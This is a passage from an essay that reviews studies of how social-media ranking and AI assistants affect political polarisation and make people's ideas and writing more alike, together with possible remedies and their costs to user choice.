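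*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the longest test of feeds. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Five groups got feeds with more constructive, surprising or reliable content, and a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The new feeds narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. That reverses about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the US, but the effect on the study's main index of polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations. The new feeds did not detectably affect well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

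These results suggest that feeds influence hostility between groups, but not by much. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so changing everyone's feed everywhere might do more. None of these experiments let people write the standard for their own feed. The nearest comparison is a 2026 study, cited by Stray and colleagues, that moved users of X between its algorithmic and chronological feeds. Switching feeds had mixed effects on political opinions and no effect on hostility between parties.

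There is less evidence on AI assistants, and it is mixed. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compared comments on one platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, mostly among less active users, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI help. More active users became less hostile. AI may have helped people write more consistently partisan comments without changing what they believed.

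In a deliberative poll, people with different views get balanced information and discuss it with one another. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that such polls narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions by 0.31 points on its scale, while conversations with AI left the gap about the same. The AI conversations did not clearly push the parties apart, but they also did not bring them closer, as discussion among people who disagree did.

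An AI designed to reduce disagreement can do so. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a study by Walter in which people talked to an AI for six minutes about American support for Ukraine. A version built to depolarise brought opinions closer together, and some of the effect remained a month later. However, it worked only for certain participants and barely changed how they felt about the other side.

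### When everyone gets the same ideas

AI could also make people too similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. They converted the replies into lists of numbers and measured how similar these were, with 1 meaning essentially identical. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

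Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those numbers need a better comparison. The original study compared them only with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests. But two replies to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas are completely different, as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief.

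| Pairs of AI replies | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Replies to unrelated requests | 0.05% |
| Replies to the same request that express different ideas | 20–32% |
| All replies to the same request, with a setting meant to add variety | 61.2% |

The models therefore repeat themselves, though less than the first comparison suggests. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, but neither team measured how often they do so now. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns of another weakness in the method, which is that this kind of similarity score responds to the length of texts before their sameness.

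Studies of AI-assisted writing give more direct evidence. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more alike. Sourati and others examined 880,000 texts and found that AI preserved their core content but made their style more uniform and less complex. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay.

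Writers in this position face a problem like the one in the house game. Each gets a better story by accepting the AI's idea and would be worse off refusing it alone, but readers end up with many similar stories. Individual users can be highly satisfied despite that loss, so their satisfaction can't be used to detect it.

How AI affects the variety of people's work depends on what it contributes. In a preregistered experiment, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared metaphors by people who were given AI-generated ideas with metaphors that people came up with themselves and AI only polished. The AI's ideas made the metaphors less varied as a group, but its polishing did not.

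Personalisation would help only if it changed the ideas in the replies. The tastes that researchers have measured best are for formatting and length, so Ruth and Karl could get replies that look quite different but both compare time to a river. A society could also have both problems, with everyone writing in the same style about separate sets of facts. The evidence that AI makes writing more alike is currently stronger than the evidence that personalised assistants drive people apart. That may be partly because researchers can compare many essays quickly, while niches take years to form.

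### Remedies and what they cost

Developers could keep facts the same for everyone and personalise how the assistant explains them. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) tested such a system in live groups of 10 to 28 people. The researchers told an AI whether a statement was true, and it adapted its argument to each person's preferred news sources and style. The paper reports that such an AI can make a group's beliefs more accurate. Most users would lose little, because few people want to be misinformed. But somebody has to decide which facts are settled, and a user who disagrees can't opt out.

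Shared defaults about values restrict choice much more. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, adding a fixed set of developers' values pulled all groups towards one centre, even when people barely influenced one another. A default that users can easily change should pull groups together less, though many people never change their settings.

An assistant can also show people other standards. After advising Karl to take the four-day week, it might add that someone who cared more about financial security would choose the senior post. The advice would still follow Karl's own standard, and the addition would take only a few seconds to read. It might also help him notice that he had started to worry about money. A teenager in a close-knit community might first hear of another way to live from a sentence like that.

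People don't always enjoy such reminders. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, one feed added news from reliable and politically varied sources. It reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, but also lowered users' ratings of their experience by 0.068. Another feed showed posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. It lowered ratings by 0.064, with no statistically significant drop in polarisation.

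A third approach, bridging-based ranking, favours content that opposing groups both value. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans like post A, while 55% of each like post B. If the parties are the same size, A has the higher average approval, at 60%. But a system that ranks posts by their approval in the less favourable group would put B first. Many Democrats then miss a post they would have liked. The method also disadvantages minorities, because a just complaint may be unpopular with everyone else for years.

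Neither of the two feeds that only promoted bridging content significantly reduced polarisation. A feed that also moved insults and outrage further down reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations, and users' ratings did not fall significantly. It may therefore be possible to reduce hostility without making feeds much worse for users, although these users had not chosen their feed and did not know which one they had.

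The easiest way to reduce the risk of sameness is to change the instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among replies that could be sorted by idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. A provider could add such instructions without any work by the user, but they would not serve someone who wanted a plain, familiar metaphor as well. An assistant could instead ask for the user's own idea before offering one, though this would be somewhat less convenient for the user.

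An assistant could avoid holding people to old preferences by updating its picture of them faster. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, this removes much of the delay, and the assistant only needs to attend to what the person values now. They also propose an assistant that weakens its influence whenever its user's values don't suit current conditions. That assistant would have to know which values do suit them, so it would be judging the user by a standard that isn't the user's own.

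Anderson, Kumar and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being, with limits to protect other people and shared facts. Users could ask the assistant to carry out tasks, think with them or challenge them, and could always overrule it. Of these remedies, this one restricts choice the least, but people who are happiest hearing only from their own side are probably the least likely to switch the mode on.
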